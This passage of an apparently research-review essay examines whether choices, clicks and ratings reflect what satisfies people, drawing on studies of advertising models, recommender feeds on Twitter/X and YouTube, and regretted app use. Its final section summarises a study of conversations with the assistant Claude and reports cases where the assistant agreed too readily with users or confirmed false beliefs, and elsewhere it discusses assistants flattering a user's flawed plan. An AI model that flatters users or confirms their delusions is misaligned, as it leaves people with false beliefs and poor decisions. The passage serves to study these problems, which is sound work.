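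Rising wages may also reduce the harm. If the client's pay had risen by half, therapy might be worth $1,500 a month to him and he would keep going. The Meaning Alignment Institute largely accepts an argument of this kind from the economist Alex Imas, who expects people to spend more on human services as AI makes other things cheaper. But it replies that buyers often can't tell what the cheap version leaves out. Suppose the app gives the client a pleasant feeling of progress, and he guesses that it's worth $400 a month to him when it's really worth $50. This mistaken belief creates a gap between what he pursues and what satisfies him, because he will now choose the app even when therapy costs $200 a session and would have served him five times as well.

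The second reason is that alternatives disappear. The essay describes a bar that gets emptier as some regulars stay home to watch Netflix, which gives the others less reason to come. The same could happen to a weekly support group that the therapy client might have joined. If four of its ten members switch to apps, the other six have a worse group, and a few more may leave. Someone who gives up on the app a year later may find no group to return to.

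The last reason is that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called this sour grapes, after the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Somebody who has used therapy apps since sixteen may think that all therapy is like that, and prefer it. The institute's evidence is from dating. Most Americans believe that relationships begun on apps succeed as often as others, while nearly 90% of recent users report frequent disappointment with the people they meet. This is weak evidence of adaptation, because the figures come from separate surveys and a person can be disappointed by many dates before finding a happy relationship.

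Adaptation would also make the harm hard to detect. The client who has used only the app may enjoy it and endorse it a year later, so two of the three usual measures of satisfaction would not reveal the harm. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare his wellbeing with that of similar people who see a therapist, or let him try both.

Sellers profit from the gap most directly through subscriptions. A therapy app earns $30 from a client who recovers after three months and $240 from one who stays for two years. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that such an app has an incentive to help people enough to keep them subscribed but not enough to solve their problem. Developers with better intentions face pressure too, because the uncomfortable parts of therapy may drive customers to a cheaper rival. The institute acknowledges that reputation and public backlash counter these pressures,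 though slowly. Its case rests mostly on plausible examples, and it doesn't measure how much of the loss comes from each mechanism.

### What this predicts for AI

If the profit motive causes the gap, a system trained and run without that motive should show little or no gap. Among commercial systems, the size and kind of gap should depend on how the seller earns money.

Suppose an assistant can solve a user's problem in 20 messages or stretch it to 60, and each message costs half a cent to compute. If advertisements bring in one cent per message, the company makes a profit of 10 cents on the short conversation and 30 on the long one. If the user pays a flat $20 a month, the long conversation costs the company an extra 20 cents and brings in nothing more. Stretching the conversation would still be profitable if it stopped one user in 50 from cancelling that month, which would be worth about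 40 cents per user. The company therefore earns more from every added message when it sells advertising, but under a subscription it gains only from whatever keeps users from cancelling.

| Source of income | What increases it | Where a gap would be likely |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Time with ads, and purchases from them | Overlong sessions and disappointing purchases |
| Flat subscription | Fewer cancellations | Reliance on the service and unsolved problems |
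| Payment for results | Results that the contract measures | Whatever the contract leaves out |

In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) show how advertising could produce the disappointing purchases. In their model, ads carry real information, but some users underestimate how often an ad makes a product look right for them when it isn't. Suppose a product suits half of all users, and its ad looks promising to everyone it suits and to 40% of the rest. A promising ad then means a 71% chance that the product will suit. A naive user who trusts the ad completely thinks the chance is 100% and buys too much. The extra demand lets the firm raise its price, which sophisticated users also pay. Both groups are worse off under advertising than under subscription, and competition between platforms doesn't reliably fix this. When naive users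 learn from bad purchases, the harm shrinks but doesn't disappear.

A field experiment on Facebook complicates the case against advertising. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 users and hid 82% of the ads from some of them. This increased time on the site by only 6%, so the ads evidently weren't much of a deterrent. In simulations based on the results, users did better under advertising than under subscription, because they dislike paying far more than they dislike ads. But the simulations hold the quality of content constant, while critics mainly accuse advertising of making the content worse. The estimates of users' benefit are also based on how users respond to ads and prices, which assumes that people pursue what satisfies them.

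The pursuit of profit can also restrain a seller. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides at each query whether to include an ad. An ad earns money at once but makes the user more likely to leave, so the company should show one only when the immediate income exceeds the long-run value of an ad-free answer. Competition pushes the company further towards ad-free answers. This result fits Hayek's faith in competition better than *Addictive Platforms* does, largely because Zhang and colleagues assume that ads drive users away, whereas addictiveness keeps them using the platform.

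OpenAI and Google now carry ads in AI products and Anthropic doesn't, but comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the profit motive. A company that sells ads also has more reason to train on engagement, so a larger gap in its products could come from the training signal instead. Comparing the free and paid versions of one assistant would mix any gap the ads caused with their effects on quality and price. In the model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), a company that introduces ads also changes the quality of some of its plans, and it can charge more for an ad-free plan that hasn't improved. Some users who previously got no useful service gain from the ads, while subscribers who never see an ad lose.

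A better test would keep the training signal the same and remove the profit motive. Suppose a university trains an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives it away and gains nothing from heavy use. If profit causes the gap, the assistant's users should show little or none. If learning from behaviour is enough to cause it, the gap should still appear wherever people approve of answers that serve them less well.

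Existing products rarely allow such a clean comparison. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when users say goodbye. One of them, Flourish, belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated social purpose but can still make a profit. Flourish is also a wellness app, so if it let users leave more readily than the others did, either its ownership or its focus on wellness could explain the difference.

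A weaker version of the view could still be true even if the university's assistant turned out to have a gap. On this version, anybody who trains on a poor signal may open a gap, but a seller who profits from it has less reason to look for it or close it. Gaps should therefore last longer after they are found when the seller profits from them. The university would be expected to retrain its assistant once surveys showed that users regretted following its advice, whereas a company might hesitate if retraining would lose it subscribers.

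The Meaning Alignment Institute's remedy would keep the profit motive but change what earns a profit. *Market Intermediaries* proposes organisations that would pool consumers, measure how their lives went and pay suppliers according to the benefit, starting with a pilot of 200 people. If the gap shrank under such a scheme, the cause would be what sellers are paid for rather than their wish to make money. But the intermediary would have to measure things like companionship well enough to pay for them, and the institute thinks dating apps sell swipes because this is hard to do.

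## The view that choices and ratings are a fair guide to satisfaction

Defenders of choice argue that choices and ratings are imperfect measures of satisfaction but usually more accurate than a designer's guess, because people know far more about their own lives. A designer can see from a log that a viewer watched two hours of celebrity gossip, but not that she had spent the day at her father's hospital bedside and wanted something undemanding. Similarly, an organisation that paid suppliers for companionship would have to decide how much a friendship was worth to each customer, and defenders of choice would leave that decision to the customer.

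The view can allow for many foolish clicks, provided that people correct them later. The most drastic correction is to leave the platform. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed people recruited through a large Chinese developer community, and 70% said they would stop using a platform that kept recommending things that looked interesting and turned out not to be. People often say they will leave and then stay, but the researchers also ran an experiment on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. The service's ranking model had counted every click as a sign of interest. In the experiment, a click counted fully only if the user then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. The model treated other clicks as weak interest in one round of tests and as rejection in the other. Next-day retention rose by 0.67%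 in one round and 0.36% in the other, while viewing time fell.

A platform does therefore lose some users when it disappoints people. But the service had misread its clicks until someone reinterpreted them, and the effect on retention was small enough for a less attentive company to miss. Zou and colleagues also note that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. The threat of losing users probably protects people better from terrible products than from mediocre ones.

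### Should a later judgement outrank an earlier one?

A later regret is one more report about an experience, and critics of feeds, who tend to treat it as the true verdict, need a further reason to trust it over the earlier choice. Somebody who stays up until one watching videos and regrets it at seven has made two partial judgements, the first while enjoying the videos but not yet tired, and the second when tired and no longer enjoying them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the point that what people say about an experience can vary with when they are asked.

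Better information can give a new preference more authority than the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences that change because a person has learned or reflected from those that change through drift, adaptation to circumstances or a deliberate decision to become different. The first kind of change produces a better-informed preference, while the others may produce one that is just different. A listener whose feed introduces her to free jazz may hate it at first and love it months later, much as Hayek's schoolchildren learned to love literature. Counting every preference shift as a harm would mean counting this one too.

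A reasonable test is whether the person would have chosen differently if they had known what they learned later. If the woman with the business plan had known about the hole in her budget, she would have wanted the assistant to point it out, so her later judgement should count for more. The woman watching videos is a harder case, because she knew at one o'clock that she would be tired. Some later judgements are also worse than the ones they replace. A man who takes sound investment advice and loses money may rate the advice poorly, although it was the best available at the time.

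Someone who has regretted forty late nights of watching videos and stays up for another knows how tired she will be. Either she thinks the videos are worth the tiredness or she can't stop, and her choice alone doesn't show which.

### How a user can train an algorithm

Even a person with conflicting impulses may get what she wants from a feed if she considers how her choices will affect what it shows her next. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* analyses when doing so benefits her. In one example, a user plays music while working. Calm music would suit her best, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. The service aims to maximise listening time. Her deliberate self again controls only whether she accepts an offer, not how long she then listens. The service uses her decision to update its estimate of what kind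 of listener she is.

If she always accepts the singer, the service has no reason to offer anything else. Refusing teaches the service what she wants, but she gives up some enjoyment now. If enough other listeners share her taste, the service may offer calm music from the start, but if most of them want the singer, she has to distinguish herself from them.

In that harder case, let r(b) be the value to her of calm music and r(a) the value of the singer. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. Accepting the singer every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing once is worth nothing at that moment, but it identifies her, because the singer's true audience never refuses. She then gets calm music from the next recommendation on, which is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is the better strategy when γ is greater than r(a)/r(b), which is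 the same as

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

The left-hand side is her effective horizon, which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she plans.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 9. Refusing the singer is then better only if her horizon is longer than 10 recommendations. Over exactly 10, the two strategies tie at 90, but over 100, refusing gives her 990 and accepting gives her 900. If the singer were worth only 5, refusing would be better for any horizon longer than 2. Users therefore find it hardest to steer away from things that are almost as good as what they want, though they also lose the least each time they accept one of these.

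A small costly signal makes this easier. Suppose the service adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes a little effort, with a cost of c. If the tempting item holds her attention k times as long as the one she wants, the horizon she needs becomes

(r(b) − r(a)/k + c)/(r(b) − r(a))

Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music, and c is 0.5. She can now press the button and still accept the singer just under half the time. At that rate the singer brings the service slightly less listening time than calm music would, so the service switches to calm music. Her first step is worth about 4 to her (half of 9, minus 0.5) instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 10 to 6. But c has to be small, because at 4.5 pressing the button would bring her no advantage.

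The result supports deferring to choice only for people who plan far enough ahead. A listener who plans only five recommendations ahead and has no button would accept the singer every time, and the service would record long, willing sessions even though she was getting less than she could. Like the two-selves model, this one assumes that she knows what each item is worth to her and that her tastes stay fixed, so it gives no reason to trust the choices of someone whom flattery has misled or whose wants the feed has changed.

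### Do people really do this?

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether people change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from them. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random for everyone, and only the instructions differed. Some participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while others believed the researchers were studying the public's taste. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and some read nothing about how it learned.

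Those who had read about likes used the like and dislike buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. Some of this difference could come from people simply following a hint. But the listening-time group used the buttons on three fewer songs than people who had read nothing, although their instructions never mentioned the buttons. They seem to have worked out that the buttons would have less effect. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more within the first five seconds, as if they were giving up some listening to teach the algorithm.

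However, if people pressed the buttons to improve their own recommendations, the information about likes should have mattered most to those who expected to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no significant sign of this.

Afterwards, about 47% of participants described acting strategically on real platforms. The figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers, and its counts varied considerably between runs. One person who wanted to hear more punk gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Another said they liked and disliked YouTube videos almost perversely, to stop the algorithm from pigeonholing them.

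People who use ratings to steer an algorithm are making active choices, which helps the case for deferring to them, but their individual ratings are harder to interpret. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a hated song was giving the algorithm an instruction. A company that took it for enjoyment would be wrong about the song, even if it then served the listener well. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might get more likes by making worse recommendations, because users would press more buttons trying to correct it. They didn't test whether acting strategically left anyone better off.

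That depends partly on whether platforms respond. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a 2022 audit of YouTube with 22,722 participants, concluded that the site's controls did little to prevent unwanted recommendations. Engadget reported that telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of them, while the "not interested" button prevented about 11%. YouTube replied, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. YouTube may therefore have intended some of what Mozilla counted as failure, but that is little help to someone trying to get rid of a topic. If each press of the music listener's button had only an 11% chance of working, she would have to plan about 46 recommendations ahead instead of 6.

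### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons, which would be a problem even if users planned perfectly. Suppose two people ask an assistant about a symptom and both prefer answer A, one because it is accurate and the other because it is calming. If their next symptom is serious and the accurate answer is alarming, the assistant can't tell from their earlier choices which answer either person should get.

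Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty or health. People judge the options by each value, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. But someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, and may not find them equal either, which a single score can't represent. Raters also typically judge something narrower than whether a response is good for the person who asked, perhaps only how well it follows instructions, so a high rating isn't a general endorsement.

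Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use preferences as evidence about people's values, but not as the target of training. They would instead train an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected. It would help someone understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and leave room for that person's values to change without manipulating them.

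Defenders of choice can reply that somebody still has to decide what those values and standards are. If the people affected bargain over the rules for an assistant, they are still expressing preferences, but about rules instead of answers. If they can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules that people would hypothetically agree on, but then a developer or a model has to guess them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves warn that a single AI system built to maximise everyone's preferences would be likely to impose its creators' values. A company that wrote the standards for an assistant with millions of users could do the same.

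This reply is strong against designers who would overrule users, but weaker when the values come from the user. The woman with the business plan could tell the assistant at the start that she wants to find every weakness before the bank does. Nobody else would need to judge her values. The assistant would only have to give that request priority over the thumbs-up she later gives to praise. Both express her preferences, so a policy of deferring to her can't settle which one to follow.

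### What would count against the view

Someone who thinks choices and ratings are a fair guide to satisfaction can explain away one regret, one change of taste or one user who quits. It would be much harder to explain away people who knew the relevant facts and, when asked later, consistently rejected what they had chosen or rated highly.

Suppose 1,000 people each bring an assistant a real plan and choose between a frank answer and a flattering one. Three months later, a researcher tells them what they had needed to know, such as the hole in the budget, but not whether the plan succeeded, so that luck doesn't affect their judgement. The researcher then shows them both answers again without reminding them which they picked. If 150 people switch from flattering to frank and 150 switch the other way, people are inconsistent, but their first choices were still a fair guide on average. If 300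 switch to frank and only 50 to flattering, the first choices were biased towards flattery, which would be strong evidence against the view, especially if most of the 300 gave the same answer again a month later. The researcher would also have to find the people who had stopped using the assistant, since those who stayed are probably the ones it suited.

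## What recommender feeds show about clicks and satisfaction

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for a consistent bias in what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picks for people. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

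The newest tweets reflect whom people chose to follow, but not what the algorithm predicted they would react to. So if the tweets the algorithm picked were angrier, that couldn't be only because users follow angry accounts. The algorithm still has some influence on this baseline, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (0.47), and the difference was larger among political tweets (0.75). The algorithm's picks also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). Readers felt angrier (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12).

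The effect on stated preference was much smaller and depended on the subject. People liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the newest tweets overall, by 0.06, but liked them less among political tweets, by 0.18. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm made people spend longer on the site, so it evidently raised engagement while hardly improving how well the feed matched what people said they wanted. The overall result counts against the idea that engagement generally works against users. For politics, however, engagement differed systematically from stated preference, and showing the newest posts would have served people better.

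### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by stated preference. They scored a tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want more like it. The new feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed and more happiness, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

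However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so readers seem to have wanted less hostility towards their own side rather than less hostility overall.

In the Facebook audit described earlier, users' quick reactions showed a racial and religious bias that their considered answers didn't. Political bias appears to be less impulsive, because people still favour their own side when they stop to think. A feed full of views the reader agrees with may therefore satisfy the reader by their own standards, and the harm would be to public debate.

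The trial had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and an engagement-based ranking had picked half of them. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had included more. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. They also cite an experiment that moved hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds without reducing likes or shares, so a platform may be able to show less hostility without losing much engagement.

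For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to choose and order posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The resulting feeds put more reliable sources at the top than a ranking by engagement did, and were about as politically mixed. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't see only one kind of content.

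But people choosing for somebody else may choose what they think a good citizen ought to read. Kim and colleagues used invented characters partly to reduce the pressure on participants to present themselves well, but acknowledge that this may have moved participants further from how they think about their own feeds. Milli and colleagues asked people what they themselves wanted to see, so their evidence is probably the better guide to how one-sided a real feed would become.

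Kim and colleagues also gave participants one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted each kind in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but hadn't engaged with such posts any more than with those from unreliable ones. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more.

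The study can't show how common this mismatch is, because it deliberately left out people who didn't have it. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 counted as having the mismatch, but the test for it was loose. It required only that someone had engaged with a low-quality post and had given that kind of post one coin or none. A person who liked all eight kinds equally would have had to give most of them one coin each, so they could have passed the test without any conflict between what they wanted and what they did.

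### Values, and replies written in anger

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about in general, rather than how they react to individual posts. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X, matched to the national population, on how much they prioritised the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model rated how strongly posts expressed each value. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

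The researchers compared the results with each person's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed and −0.15 for the posts the algorithm promoted from among them. People had chosen accounts that broadly fitted their values, and the algorithm tended to pick out the posts that fitted less well.

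The mismatch was mostly among Democrats. The table shows how strongly, on average, users' own values correlated with what the algorithm promoted and with what users did in the next 24 hours.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

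In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20), but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, so most recorded engagement wasn't a misleading sign of what they valued. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a summary for the public, goes too far when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Replies were the exception, because people sometimes reply to argue, and X's published code had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, the algorithm learns that such posts get replies, and it shows them more of those posts.

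The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues didn't test the loop by experiment, and the data on participants' own behaviour contain 961 distinct acts of engagement by 149 people. Only 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65 replies. Replies were also much less mismatched with Democrats' values than the algorithm was, so the algorithm would have to weight them very heavily for them to explain its mismatch. Other users' behaviour may explain some of the remaining mismatch. The posts that attracted the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', and earlier work, including experiments by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), found that X's algorithm favours conservative content.

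X seems to have found something similar on its own. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said in response to coverage of the study that the feed no longer favours replies in this way. Bier said X had known that angry replies were bringing people more of the same. X had recently given predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is roughly right, much of the problem came from one setting that the company could correct once it noticed.

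People can be satisfied with a feed that doesn't match their values. A woman who cares deeply about others, for example, may want to read about a cruel policy, including posts that defend it and express very little caring. Participants thought the algorithm slightly favored posts that fitted their values, with average correlations of 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. Either they overlooked the mismatch or they judge a feed by something other than how well it fits their values. If they overlooked it, they would have had little reason to leave or adjust their settings.

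Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people re-rank their own X feeds using Schwartz's values. Users could set a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed it, from 0 to 6. The feed then sorted posts by

score = sum over values of (weight × strength of the value in the post)

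Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5. A post that rates 4 for caring and 2 for reputation scores 4 − 1 = 3, so it appears above a post that rates 2 for caring and 0 for everything else.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared X's ordering with one based on a single value they held strongly, and picked out the value-based feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight, but only 62% if they had changed more.

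Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the average rank correlation between the new order and X's was only 0.06, so any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But the low correlation doesn't establish this, because ranking posts by length might also produce an order unrelated to X's. The new feed also ignored whether a post was funny, recent or about a subject the reader followed. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed they had asked for, but not whether they enjoyed it or were glad to have read it.

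### Wanting to have read something

People may idealise their preferences when they state them. To find out, a researcher has to give people what they say they want and see how they respond. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did this with news articles.

The researchers first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of a set of articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both preferences for new readers. In the main experiment, 6,488 people each received one recommendation, selected by their predicted actual preference, by their predicted ideal preference or at random. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the results also include people who weren't already keen to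 read it.

The important comparison is among the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. For them, the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, while the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
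| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked on the first model's articles more and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they endorsed the second model's articles more. Whether the first model satisfied people therefore depends on whether satisfaction is measured by enjoyment or by later endorsement. A platform that learned from clicks would have favoured the scandal, which people did enjoy more.

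The result also suggests that people meant their stated ideals, since after reading the articles they still endorsed the ideal ones more. But they were asked only minutes later, and someone who says they ideally want to read about pensions may feel obliged to say that doing so did them good. Asking again after a month, when some of them had used the tips or forgotten them, would have been more informative. Khambatta and colleagues also found that both kinds of recommendation beat random articles on every measure, so even a system that caters to what people actually want, including their temptations, serves them better than one that uses no information about them.

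### Regretted use

All of these studies look at posts or articles at a single moment, so they show what a feed selects but not whether people come to want more of it or use the feed more than they would like. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied use over time. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over several months.

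The study defines addiction as a combination of a self-control problem, which means using something more today than one would have chosen in advance, and habit formation, which means that using it today increases the demand for it tomorrow. It tested for each with a separate randomised treatment.

To test for habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Cutting use evidently makes it easier to use less later. By the same reasoning, heavy use makes it harder, which is relevant to whether feeds change tastes.

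To test for self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for restrictions suggests that they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

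Allcott and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes because the apps are habit-forming, so extra use today leads to more use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. In the theory of impulsive and deliberate selves, those 48 minutes would be the time people spend after they have had enough. The theory also assumes that people forecast their own use correctly on average, which was nearly true here, since participants in the control group underestimated their future use by about 4%.

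The average covers large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. For them, time spent may be a reasonable guide to what they want, at least as they see it.

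People who were paid to use the apps less scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. People who were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks had a gain of the same size. Regretted use seems to take up people's time and attention more than it makes them unhappy, though a few weeks may be too short to tell.

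People can overuse an app and still be better off with it. Someone who meant to spend 40 minutes on YouTube but spent an hour may value the planned 40 minutes far more than he regrets the extra 20. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's net benefit to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

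The experiment also can't show how much of the overuse comes from training on engagement. It changed prices and limits but not the feeds, and people overuse things that no algorithm has selected. An experiment that also randomly assigned some people to a chronological feed, and compared how strict a limit each group then chose, would help separate overuse caused by engagement training from overuse that would happen anyway. The feeds have also changed since 2020 and now include far more short video.

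### When everyone would rather that nobody used it

People can also use a platform more than is good for them without losing self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, is about people who use a platform but would prefer that nobody used it.

Suppose a student would be happiest if nobody at her university used a certain app. When everyone uses it, she is worse off by the equivalent of $5 a month, because it takes up time and makes her compare herself with others. But if she alone left, she would miss invitations and conversations and be $30 a month worse off than if nobody used it. She would therefore want at least $25 a month to leave by herself, but would pay up to $5 a month for everyone to leave. If most students feel as she does, they are all worse off than without the app, and none of them can fix this by leaving alone.

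She makes this choice deliberately. She would say that she should be on the app as long as the others are, whether you asked her before she opened it, while she was using it or the next morning. Allcott and colleagues' participants were willing to pay for limits on their own phones, but she wouldn't want a limit on hers even if it were free. She might vote for a rule that applied to everybody.

The student's behaviour correctly shows that she prefers staying on the app to leaving it by herself, but it can't show that she would prefer the app not to exist, because nobody offers her that choice. Asking her in a survey whether she wants to keep her account wouldn't reveal that preference either. If an economist valued the app by how much each user would need to be paid to leave while the others stayed, they would count $25 a month as the student's benefit, although the app makes her $5 worse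 off. Estimates of a platform's value based on such payments could be much too high.

Galbraith's account of emulation anticipated part of this. A trap of this kind could form around a chronological feed, without an engagement-trained algorithm. Better ranking might make the student's time on the app more pleasant, but she would still lose out by being the only one to leave. An algorithm that keeps her friends online for longer could make that loss greater, and some of those friends may be there only because they can't stop scrolling. Allcott and colleagues leave such effects between users out of their model, and note that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems would add more to total use than they estimate.

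## What users approve of in AI assistants and how they judge it later

People probably rate an assistant's answers more deliberately than they click on a feed, but they usually do so before trying the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, including some in which the user had already acted on the advice.

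### Conversations that could lead people astray

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what somebody's values are, so the researchers mainly looked for disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They distinguish three kinds:

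- Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant could leave the user with a false belief, for example by confirming that the user's colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands moral questions to the assistant, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

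A conversation can have this potential without harming anyone. For example, a shy man who asks Claude to write his message to a woman he likes may be delighted with the result.

Claude models graded about 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. In a mild case of reality distortion potential, Claude might let a mistaken statistic pass, and in a severe one it might confirm a delusion. Anthropic gives roughly these frequencies:

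| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. These figures are approximate because the researchers checked the model's grading leniently. Its grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, and a mild case graded as moderate would count as agreement.

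When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common reason was that Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already thought. Claude seldom created the risk by making things up.

### Higher ratings, except where people showed regret

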